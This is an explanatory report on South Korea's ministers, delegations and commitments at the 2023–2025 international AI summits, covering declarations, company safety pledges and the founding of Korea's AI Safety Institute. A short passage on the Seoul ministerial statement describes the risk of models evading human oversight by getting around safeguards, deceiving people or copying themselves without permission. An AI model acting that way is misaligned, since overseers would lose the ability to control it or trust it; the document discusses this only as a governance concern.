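# South Korea's ministers and delegations at the international AI summits, 2023–2025

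## Bletchley Park, November 2023: Korea's first delegation and what it agreed to

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024 and the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes the summits as the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance. South Korea attended the first summit, co-hosted the second with the United Kingdom and sent its science minister to the third.

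At Bletchley, ministers responsible for AI or digital policy met in one session, and heads of state or government, or their representatives, met in a smaller leaders' session on the second day. The main subject of both sessions was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could cause harm, but sets no technical threshold. In November 2023 the usual example was GPT-4. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day's roundtables, gives it as an example of "the latest frontier AI systems".

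In Korea, the president and two ministries share the work. The president supervises the whole administration under Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2020) publishes in English. The Ministry of Science and ICT leads on AI policy, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it "controls and coordinates foreign relations". Their responsibilities were still not firmly divided in 2023. In September, a vice-minister of science told reporters that there were "no concrete discussions yet" on a single body to coordinate digital policy. Just before Bletchley, the science minister chaired a meeting of 24 ministries on digital policy, as The Asia Business Daily's *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum* reported.

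The summit texts are political statements that governments agree to in public, and no court or treaty body can hold a government to them. People often write that countries "signed" them, but the word is loose. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses it for the Bletchley Declaration, which has no signature block and no clause on ratification or breach, only a list of "the countries represented". A treaty, as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains, lays down legal rights and obligations, and a state that breaches it bears legal responsibility. Once duly concluded, it has the same effect as Korean domestic law. The ministry's handbook on treaty work, *알기쉬운조약업무* (2023), has a separate chapter for agreements between states that create no legal rights or duties, and the summit texts fall into that category. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from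 BIICL, a British institute of international law, argues that non-binding AI texts carry no legal penalties yet shape national policy through consensus and shared commitments. Whether that happened in Korea depends on what the government did afterwards.

### The delegation and its message

Lee Jong-ho, the Minister of Science and ICT, attended in person on both days. President Yoon Suk Yeol joined the leaders' session on 2 November by video from Seoul. Korea's ministerial representation was fairly senior, whereas Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministers' session, according to its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023).

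The British government also invited two Korean executives. Cheun Kyung-whoon was chief technology officer of Samsung Electronics' device division and president of Samsung Research. Ha Jung-woo ran the innovation centre of Naver Cloud, part of the country's main internet portal company, and later took public office. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* reported the news from Ha's Facebook post. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, names both companies separately from the Korean government.

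Lee gave a keynote speech on the first day about what policymakers should do to reduce AI's risks. His central point, as reported in The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, was that governments must secure adequate reliability and safety "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". The British summary of the roundtable on national policymakers, whose theme matches Lee's, instead emphasises that regulation and innovation "do not sit at opposite ends of the spectrum" and that regulation can even drive innovation, for instance through product safety laws. The UK government did not attribute points to individual speakers, so the summary does not show how much of Lee's speech went into the discussion.

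Lee then presented the Digital Bill of Rights, a charter his ministry had announced on 25 September 2023. It has a preamble, six chapters and 28 articles. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* lists its five principles as freedom and rights in the digital environment, fair access and equal opportunity, safety and trust, innovation based on autonomy and creativity, and human welfare. At Bletchley the Korean side shortened these to freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity.

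Most of the charter concerns digital life in general, from access to services to rest from online work, but a few articles bear directly on what Korea said at the summit. According to the outline in Digital Watch's *South Korea's Digital Bill of Right*, Article 18 covers preventing and managing digital risks, Article 20 false information, Article 23 regulation that respects private autonomy, and Article 28 universal digital norms and a global mechanism to govern digital risks. The charter is "legally nonbinding", as the journalist Lee Jae-lim wrote in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*, which quotes a vice-minister who hoped that lawmakers and companies would follow it much as judges follow the constitution.

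Korea also wanted a new international organisation for AI under the United Nations. Yoon had first suggested an international body for digital norms in Paris in June 2023, and he repeated the idea in a New York speech that September. At Bletchley, Lee and Yoon both pressed for a UN organisation for AI, and Yoon promised to host an event, the AI Global Forum, to support it. The proposal is not in the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries resolve to work "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". Participants did welcome the potential role of the AI advisory body that the UN had already launched in October.

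Yoon's speech to the other leaders dealt mostly with social harms. He said that generative AI had made life easier and industry more productive, but that the digital gap was widening the economic gap and "rapidly increasing disinformation can undermine our freedom" and threaten elections. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) took the quotation from his office. He argued that everyone should have a fair chance to compete and innovate and that all of society should share the benefits. He also promised to cooperate with the UN's advisory body and with an "AI Safety Network" proposed at the summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several attendees also raised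 the danger of AI interference in elections.

The rest of Korea's message is known mainly from Korean sources. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), reported that Lee had urged developing low-power AI chips to cut AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, and that many participants responded with "significant interest and support". The British summary mentions a discussion of environmentally sustainable AI but does not name those who raised it.

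Lee's delegation held bilateral meetings with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. It also met the United Nations and visited the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, to discuss joint projects. In these meetings the Koreans reviewed existing cooperation in science and technology and said they favoured minimal regulation to avoid slowing the industry's growth. They also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. The Ministry of Science and ICT said the talks produced commitments to "mutual policy cooperation", but it named no agreement, project or date.

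### Three texts

Korea joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China and the United States. Attending the summit did not mean a country had joined the Declaration. New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but did not join until 23 October 2024.

The Declaration is mostly a statement of shared beliefs. Countries "affirm", "recognise" and "encourage", and at their firmest they "resolve". They accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and name cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They also say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

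The agenda for governments has two parts. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", which include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise. Countries set their own policies, collaborate "as appropriate", and recognise that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. Korea could therefore agree to this without changing any policy it already had. The text also invites countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Both Lee and the British government were arguing for something similar, so the phrase is poor evidence of Korean influence.

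The second text came from the leaders' session the next day, and a smaller group backed it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what a session agreed. It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom) and the European Union, but not China. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

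Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models, before and after release, for capabilities that could endanger national security, public safety or society, but they make no promise about the testing itself. This role covers models developed within their own countries, under their own laws. Governments work with one another "as appropriate" and take account of international standards "where possible". The statement then lists what governments plan to do, with limits on nearly every item.

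| What governments plan | The limit |
|---|---|
| Invest in public capability for testing and other safety research | "depending on their circumstances" |
| Work on this with companies and with other governments | with other governments "as appropriate" |
| Promote consistent approaches to evaluation | no deadline and no common method |
| Share results with countries where a model will be deployed | where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately" |
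| Develop best practices together | only in "this emerging area", with no date |
| Exchange skills and second staff to one another | they will "explore arrangements" |
| Collaborate on safety research | they will "develop arrangements" |
| Share testing methods and standards | they will "work towards" methods; standards follow "in due course" |

For most of these items, governments "will plan to" act, which qualifies the commitment further. The UK government, as host, described the outcome in stronger terms. In its summary of the summit, it wrote that countries and companies had signed up to "state-led testing" of new models ahead of their launch, and in a press release it called the result a "ground-breaking plan". Korea had undertaken to invest in the ability to test models, if its circumstances allowed, but these descriptions imply that it had undertaken to test them before their release.

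None of the ten companies is Korean, although Samsung and Naver both attended the summit. The clause on evaluating models at home therefore applied first to the governments of the countries where those companies were based, above all the United States. Because other countries' models are deployed in Korea, the parts on investing in its own testers and sharing results were more practical for it. Britain, the host, made the one concrete contribution. It had launched an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and it offered to help other countries build similar capability. Korea did not announce an institute of its own at Bletchley.

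In the third text, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries represented at the summit, including Korea, agreed to support an independent scientific report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and provided the secretariat. A group of academics would write the report, with advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries. It was to summarise existing research, without new material or policy recommendations, and be published before the next summit.

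This was the easiest of the three to carry out and to check. Korea had to do little more than supply an expert, and it did. Slides from Korea AISI, the AI safety institute that the country later set up, list Professor Kyoung Mu Lee as Korea's member of the advisory panel.

### Co-host of the next meeting

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced in her opening remarks on 1 November that Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the one after that (Reuters, in The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). The same day, Yoon's office described a smaller event, a "mini virtual summit" that Korea would hold with Britain to check progress before the second full conference a year later (The Korea Times, 2023). The British summary of 2 November also states that Korea "has agreed to co-host a mini virtual summit" and that France would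 then host "the next in-person Summit". In these accounts, neither government explained why Korea was chosen or which of the two had proposed it.

The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* shows that by the following spring the plan had grown into a virtual leaders' session followed by ministers' talks in Seoul.

Participants at Bletchley raised more ambitious ideas and agreed to return to them at the Korean and French summits. Several wanted to put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing eventually. Others suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them, or that governments should test models during training. Korea would co-host that discussion, which was awkward because it had told its partners in private meetings that it wanted as little regulation as possible.

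Back in Seoul, Lee presented the trip as a success at a briefing on 7 November. His ministry listed three achievements: learning about other countries' policies and presenting Korea's own, playing a "significant role" at the summit, and holding the bilateral meetings. The evidence for the "significant role" is mixed. The ministry based this claim on Lee's opening and closing statements at the ministers' session. The Korea Times confirms that he gave a keynote and a closing speech about the mini summit, but Donelan gave the summit's opening remarks. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain each chaired one of the eight roundtables on the first day, and no Korean chaired any. The UK government did acknowledge Korea's earlier work. It credited Korea for its "New Digital Order" proposal, the wider programme behind the Digital Bill of Rights, and listed the proposal beside initiatives from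 China and the African Union. It also mentioned a conference on military AI that Korea had co-hosted with the Netherlands in February 2023.

Other claims come only from the ministry. It reported "numerous requests for meetings" from countries that expected Korean leadership, and The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit* repeated this from the briefing. This may well be true, since other countries would naturally want to meet a future host. The ministry also described Korea as a "global powerhouse" in very large AI models, but the British summary contains no similar description.

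A Korean newspaper editorial of 6 November, *Strengthen AI safety* (2023), argued that Korea needed to make AI more reliable and warned that there was "little preparation in place" for the threats frontier AI might bring. At the briefing, Lee cautiously promised that his ministry would study the summit's new ideas, including a framework for safety testing and an AI safety institute, and would make policy after consulting the private sector.

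## Seoul, May 2024: who presided and who took part

The AI Seoul Summit opened on the evening of 21 May 2024 with the leaders' session, which President Yoon and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired by video. The next afternoon, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan co-chaired the ministers' session in person in Seoul. Korea also hosted the AI Global Forum that day for a wider audience.

Several parts of the Korean government shared the work. The Ministry of Science and ICT hosted the ministers' session with its British counterpart, while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs organised the Forum, according to CSIS. The foreign minister hosted the welcome reception on 21 May, and the presidential office briefed the press on the leaders' session. Their roles overlapped somewhat, since Lee announced a pledge by technology companies at the Foreign Ministry's Forum.

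### The leaders' session and its wider theme

Yoon and Sunak's session was scheduled for 8:30 to 10 p.m. in Seoul, according to the Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the hosts invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia and the heads of the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, but not China. The resulting declaration, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries and the European Union, the same governments that had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley.

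The hosts planned to ask a few participants how they were keeping the promises made at Bletchley, according to the British government's programme for the two days, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Business leaders from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Naver and Samsung attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, said by video that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation" (*Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*, The Korea Times).

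*Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "universal guardrails" and supported a UN office for AI. This was close to what Korea had proposed at Bletchley. Yet Yoon welcomed the first UN resolution on AI without mentioning a new organisation (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

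Yoon spent most of the speech on the summit's theme, which had widened from safety at Bletchley to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". He argued that innovation would drive economic growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI regardless of where they lived or what they earned, and he thought the technology's progress would not last without it. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, gave reporters a simpler reason for the new theme, which was that leaders should discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner".

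There was also a diplomatic reason. By 2024 the G7, the OECD, the UN and others had their own AI initiatives. In his speech on 22 May, *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (Cho, 2024), Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul warned that these could produce "a patchwork of regulations" that would burden companies and leave people's rights unclear. He hoped that three shared priorities would keep the efforts moving in the same direction.

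The theme suited Korea in other ways. Cho described the country as a leading producer of both AI software and hardware, and Lee had argued at Bletchley that safety measures should not hinder development. Making innovation a goal alongside safety formally put that view on the agenda. The theme was not purely Korean, though, since the UK and Korea had already promised talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits in an announcement the UK government published in April.

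Opinions on the change differed. CSIS found "some merit" in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the British campaign group Connected by Data told Computer Weekly, for its *AI Seoul Summit review*, that the wider scope was the summit's main strength because it brought in known harms and relied less on speculation.

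### Lee and Donelan's session

The ministers met at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST). The official programme gave Lee and Donelan equal billing as chairs, and they held the closing press briefing together.

The first of their two agenda items was "action to strengthen AI safety". Countries were to present the work of their AI safety institutes and discuss how experts could cooperate. They were also to use the interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley to discuss emerging risks, ways of reducing them and the next steps towards the final report. Japan, for example, described the institute it had launched that February and said it would work with partners on compatible standards for assessing risk. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported this in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications,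 Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024).

The second item, "approach for sustainability and resilience", covered harm that AI might do even when a model works as intended. The programme mentions AI's demand for energy, its effects on jobs, mass-produced disinformation and bias. Lee had a proposal ready on energy, since he had already promoted low-power AI chips at Bletchley.

In his opening remarks, Lee said that generative AI had advanced faster than expected in the six months since he and Donelan met at Bletchley. He promised to look for "concrete and practical measures" on safety and sustainable development, and said ministers would discuss what governments had to do to make societies resilient to AI's side effects, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*.

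Lee's closing remarks focused more on Korea's role. Donelan often spoke of a "Bletchley Effect", and Lee now hoped for a "Seoul Effect" that would unite international efforts on all three goals. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* also quotes him as saying that Korea would build on the leadership it had gained by hosting. In the British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, he promised closer cooperation among AI safety institutes and offered to share successful examples of low-power chips. This time the ministers' joint statement also included the chips, which is better evidence of Korean influence than anything in the Bletchley texts.

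### The AI Global Forum

At Bletchley, Yoon had promised this event as a way of supporting a UN organisation for AI. Its purpose had broadened by the time it took place at KIST on 22 May. Cho presented it as a place where governments, companies, academics and civil society could talk face to face, and he did not call for a new UN body in his speech.

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo opened the Forum with Cho and Lee. He called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market". He also pointed to the Digital Bill of Rights and to a Korean project supporting digital change in Southeast Asia, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. A high-level roundtable filled the morning. The afternoon's expert sessions overlapped with the ministers' meeting and were to be streamed on YouTube.

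One keynote speaker, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs an AI investment firm, disagreed with much of what the governments were doing. He argued that "risks are a function of the application, not the technology", and wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone, as Yonhap reported in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). The ministers, meeting on the same site, were agreeing to work on risk thresholds for those models. Marc Raibert, founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics, gave the other keynote, on what robots might do for industry and for elderly and disabled people.

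### Who attended and who joined the text

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union backed the ministerial statement, though news reports often gave the number as 28 countries. But the British government's participants list, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 20 governments.

| Governments | On the participants list | Named in the ministerial statement |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific: Korea, Japan, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia. Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine. North America: the United States, Canada. Middle East and Africa: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Rwanda | Yes | Yes |
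| Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No |

Neither the list nor the British press release explains the eight extra names. Most likely, governments could join the statement without sending anyone to Seoul. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported that the Dutch government had said in April that it would not attend, but the statement names the Netherlands. It also names Italy, which the Japanese ministry leaves out of its list of 19 governments at the ministers' session. Italy was probably on the British list because it took part in the leaders' session.

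The programme describes the ministers' session as including representatives of 30 countries involved in the scientific report, but far fewer countries came. The hosts may have offered the text to all 30, but this is a guess.

China's absence from the statement is harder to explain, because it had joined the Bletchley Declaration and sent an official delegation to Seoul. The British press release gives no reason. It notes that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to further engagement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent were also on the participants list, and the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed one of the two company pledges.

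### What the companies promised

The pledges overlap in subject and signatories, but the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more demanding. They came out on 21 May with 16 signatories, including Naver and Samsung Electronics. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit if it did not already have one, according to the British press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The framework has to set out how the company measures the risks of its frontier models, at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and how it will stay below that threshold. A company that cannot do so promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

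Lee announced the second pledge at the Forum the next day. Fourteen companies initially signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), and the American network company Cisco joined in August. Six of the original signatories were Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, KT, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. The companies promised internal risk management and safety research, and said they would "work towards" methods such as watermarks that let users recognise AI-generated content. Most of the other commitments concern industrial and social policy, including help for start-ups, training for specialists and services for vulnerable groups. The pledge sets no risk thresholds or deadlines and does not commit companies to stop any activity.

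Both Korean signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published frameworks, though of different kinds. Naver (2024) announced its framework on 17 June, less than a month after the summit. It covered two dangers, misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. Naver would periodically assess its most capable systems for the risk of losing control. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* called the framework the first attempt of its kind in Korea. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included it in a comparison of companies' frontier safety policies.

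Naver changed direction with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, which is mainly about the safety of services such as its shopping agent. Naver reasonably argues that checking each model separately is no longer enough, because a service may now combine several models, its own and other companies'. But the new framework builds only on the misuse half of the old one. It classifies risks to life and physical safety, economic value and fair treatment, and has no separate category for loss of control. It requires impact assessments before the riskiest services launch and makes the board responsible for final decisions. It sets no threshold at which Naver would stop developing a model, although that was the central promise of 2024.

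Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework*, which concerns AI that runs on consumer devices, is further from what the companies agreed to. It does not define a severe or intolerable risk. It describes how Samsung checks data, tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a "red team" attack them to find weaknesses. If testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. METR mentioned the framework only in a footnote, among "similar documents" that companies had published in response to the Seoul commitments.

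On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung writes that it announced the framework around the Paris summit and so fulfilled its commitments under the Business Pledge. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although these were the ones that required a framework by that date.

The six Korean companies reported their progress on the Business Pledge at a meeting with the government in November 2024. They described their risk management plans, research and internal governance, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*. The pledge contains few measurable promises, so it is difficult to say what would have counted as failing to meet it.

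### Complaints about the summit

Some of the criticism came before the summit. In April, Reuters reported that far fewer leaders and ministers were expected than at Bletchley. Canada said it would not attend, although it later did, and the EU's three chief technology regulators stayed away. A British government spokesperson replied that Seoul would "build on the momentum of Bletchley Park". The hosts' stronger defence was that they had announced a small, mostly virtual meeting from the start, and CSIS thought lower attendance was unsurprising. The British government weakened this defence on the opening day by calling the summit one of the largest AI gatherings ever held.

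On 20 May six Korean civil society groups, including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, complained that the hosts had not properly disclosed who would take part or how the summit would run. They said groups critical of the government's AI policy "were not even invited". They wanted international rules to be set in an open forum where all countries took part equally, "rather than in an elite club of a few developed countries". They also accused the science ministry of contradicting itself by warning about deepfakes while defending an AI bill that contained no penalties.

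The participants list partly supports this. It includes foreign civil society bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute, but the only Korean organisations in that section are two universities. The "elite club" charge fits the leaders' session best, since every country there was wealthy. India, the Philippines and Rwanda sent representatives to the ministers' session. However, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia are among the countries named in the ministerial statement but not on the participants list.

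Lee said at the close that governments, companies, academia and civil society had made progress together, but this does not show who chose the guests. Outsiders could watch the part of the Forum that was publicly streamed. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was on the list, told Computer Weekly that the shortage of civil society and trade union voices at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". He also objected to relying on voluntary pledges, because companies "can simply decide to walk away". In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, welcomed the company commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

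## What Korea agreed to in Seoul and how far it has carried it out

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, on 21 May 2024. The ministers adopted the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. Like the Bletchley texts, all three are political statements and do not legally bind Korea.

### The leaders' two texts

Korea, nine other countries and the European Union backed the Declaration. Yoon's office called it the first agreement among heads of state at the AI summits, according to Asia Economy's *President Yoon*. That description is fair, because the leaders at Bletchley had left it to the host to record what they agreed.

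In the Declaration, the leaders recognise safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They want countries' rules on AI to be compatible, and they continue to support the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. They also "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, and "strive" to promote cooperation among them. Korea had no institute at the time, and this wording did not oblige it to found one. The leaders use their firmest wording on participation, saying they "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. They set no date for this. The day before the Declaration, Korean civil society groups had complained that the hosts had left them out.

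The same governments joined the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which the UK government published in 2024. It concerns cooperation among AI safety institutes and similar bodies. In it, they affirm their "intention" to use shared scientific assessments, express a "shared intent to take steps" towards compatible methods, and state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

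The text says the practical steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together, so a government could do none of these and still be consistent with it. The Asia Business Daily quoted Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul as saying the text contained "concrete action plans on safety", which was a generous description. The network is the easiest part to check, and governments founded it six months later.

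### What the ministers agreed

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union joined the ministerial statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the full text. Some parts are worded much more strongly than others.

| Wording, from weaker to stronger | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" | Managing frontier AI risks at home, outside evaluation of models, the role of safety institutes | None |
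| "encourage" | Accountability among developers, energy-efficient AI | None |
| "plan to" | Sharing test data among institutes, identifying thresholds for severe risk | For the thresholds only, before the Paris summit |
| "resolve to" | Working together on future scientific reports about AI risk | None for future reports; ministers "look forward to" the first final report before Paris |
| "are committed to" | Access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, AI education, support for advances in AI | None |

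In the Seoul ministerial statement, ministers use "committed" only in the sections on innovation and inclusivity, and in the safety section they go no further than "plan to". This wording is close to the position Lee Jong-ho had taken since Bletchley, though every other government in the group accepted it too.

Paragraph 1.2 requires little of the government. In it, ministers "recognize our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" for frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. The clause could apply to Kanana, for example, because the Korean internet company Kakao developed it in Korea. It would not apply in Korea to an American model, however many Koreans used it. The government would first have to decide whether Kanana was a frontier model and whether it could pose a severe risk, and ministers set no measure for either.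 If it decided that both were true, its role would be to promote an evaluation by someone outside Kakao. It could test the model itself, pay someone else to do so or perhaps just publish guidance.

The clause does not require testing before release, although the leaders' statement on testing at Bletchley had covered that stage. It also does not require Kakao to act on the results. Korea's institute later evaluated Kanana and published the results, so Korea can reasonably say that it acted in line with the clause.

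The next two paragraphs each describe a possible severe risk. Paragraph 1.3 covers a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Ministers did not define how much help would be meaningful. Paragraph 1.4 covers a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers noted that they needed more evidence on models that can act with little supervision.

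These two paragraphs influenced the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment*, which gives the same two dangers, in very similar words, as examples of risks that need management at the national level. It attributes them to "global discussions" without naming the summit, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence.

In paragraph 1.6, ministers plan to share best practices and evaluation data "as appropriate" through their institutes and to collaborate on testing guidelines. They also want testing methods to account for different cultures and languages, which matters to Korea because its companies build models for Korean speakers.

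In paragraph 2.4, ministers encourage companies to use low-power AI chips, efficient models and environmentally friendly data centres. The Asia Business Daily put the chips in its headline but did not report who had proposed including them. Circumstantial evidence points to Korea. Lee had promoted these chips at Bletchley, and a month before the Seoul summit his government had drawn up the *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), a plan to make Korea one of the world's top three AI countries. Low-power AI and new AI chips are among the plan's nine research areas, according to a chart from the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology. Paragraph 2.4 helped to advertise a Korean industrial priority, but it requires almost nothing of governments.

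### The promise on thresholds

W3 is the most specific of the "way forward" paragraphs at the end. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They would also define the dangerous capabilities involved, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was the only deadline they set for their own work. Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) called finding such thresholds the core of the statement's safety part.

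It is unclear whether governments ever produced the proposals. The Korea AI Safety Institute's slides on its international work cover the scientific report, the network and joint tests of models, but not a proposal on thresholds or any Korean contribution to one. The institute's page on safety assessment does not set a level of severe risk either. Governments may have exchanged drafts privately, but an unpublished draft would have done little to help companies decide when to stop developing a model.

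Korea later adopted a threshold in its own law, based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. In Seoul, ministers had instead suggested (in 1.2) looking at a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it.

### The institute and the network

Yoon told the other leaders on 21 May that Korea would set up an AI safety institute and join the global network. He had not announced this publicly before, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The next day Lee named the host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large research body based in Daejeon. The presidential office had said the institute would open within the year, and it opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul. This was Korea's clearest promise from the summit, though Yoon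 made it in a speech and it was not in any of the three texts.

Accounts differ on where the idea for the AI safety institute came from. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) called it a follow-up to the summit, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* describes its work as "in line with the Seoul Declaration". But a presidential official told Asia Economy that the institute grew out of the April plan for AI and chips, in which safety was one of the nine areas. The plan's chart lists safety research, such as explainable AI and deepfake detection, but no new institution. Lee had also promised after Bletchley to study the idea of an institute. Most likely, Korea was already moving towards one, and hosting the summit gave the government a reason to announce it and a deadline to meet.

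The ministry appointed Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as director on 12 November 2024. His term runs to November 2027, according to Asia Economy's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. At the institute's opening, he promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and said it would help Korean companies expand abroad. Twenty-four Korean companies and institutions joined the institute's consortium.

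Korea's AI Safety Institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, compared with about 130 at the British institute, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. Kim, the institute's first director, expected funding to rise sharply in 2026 and wanted to use the increase to expand testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

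Kim had attended the founding of the network of institutes in San Francisco on 20 November, a week before the opening. The United States chaired the network, and the other nine members were Korea, Britain, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the European Union. Kenya was the only member that had not joined the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy had joined the Declaration but not the network.

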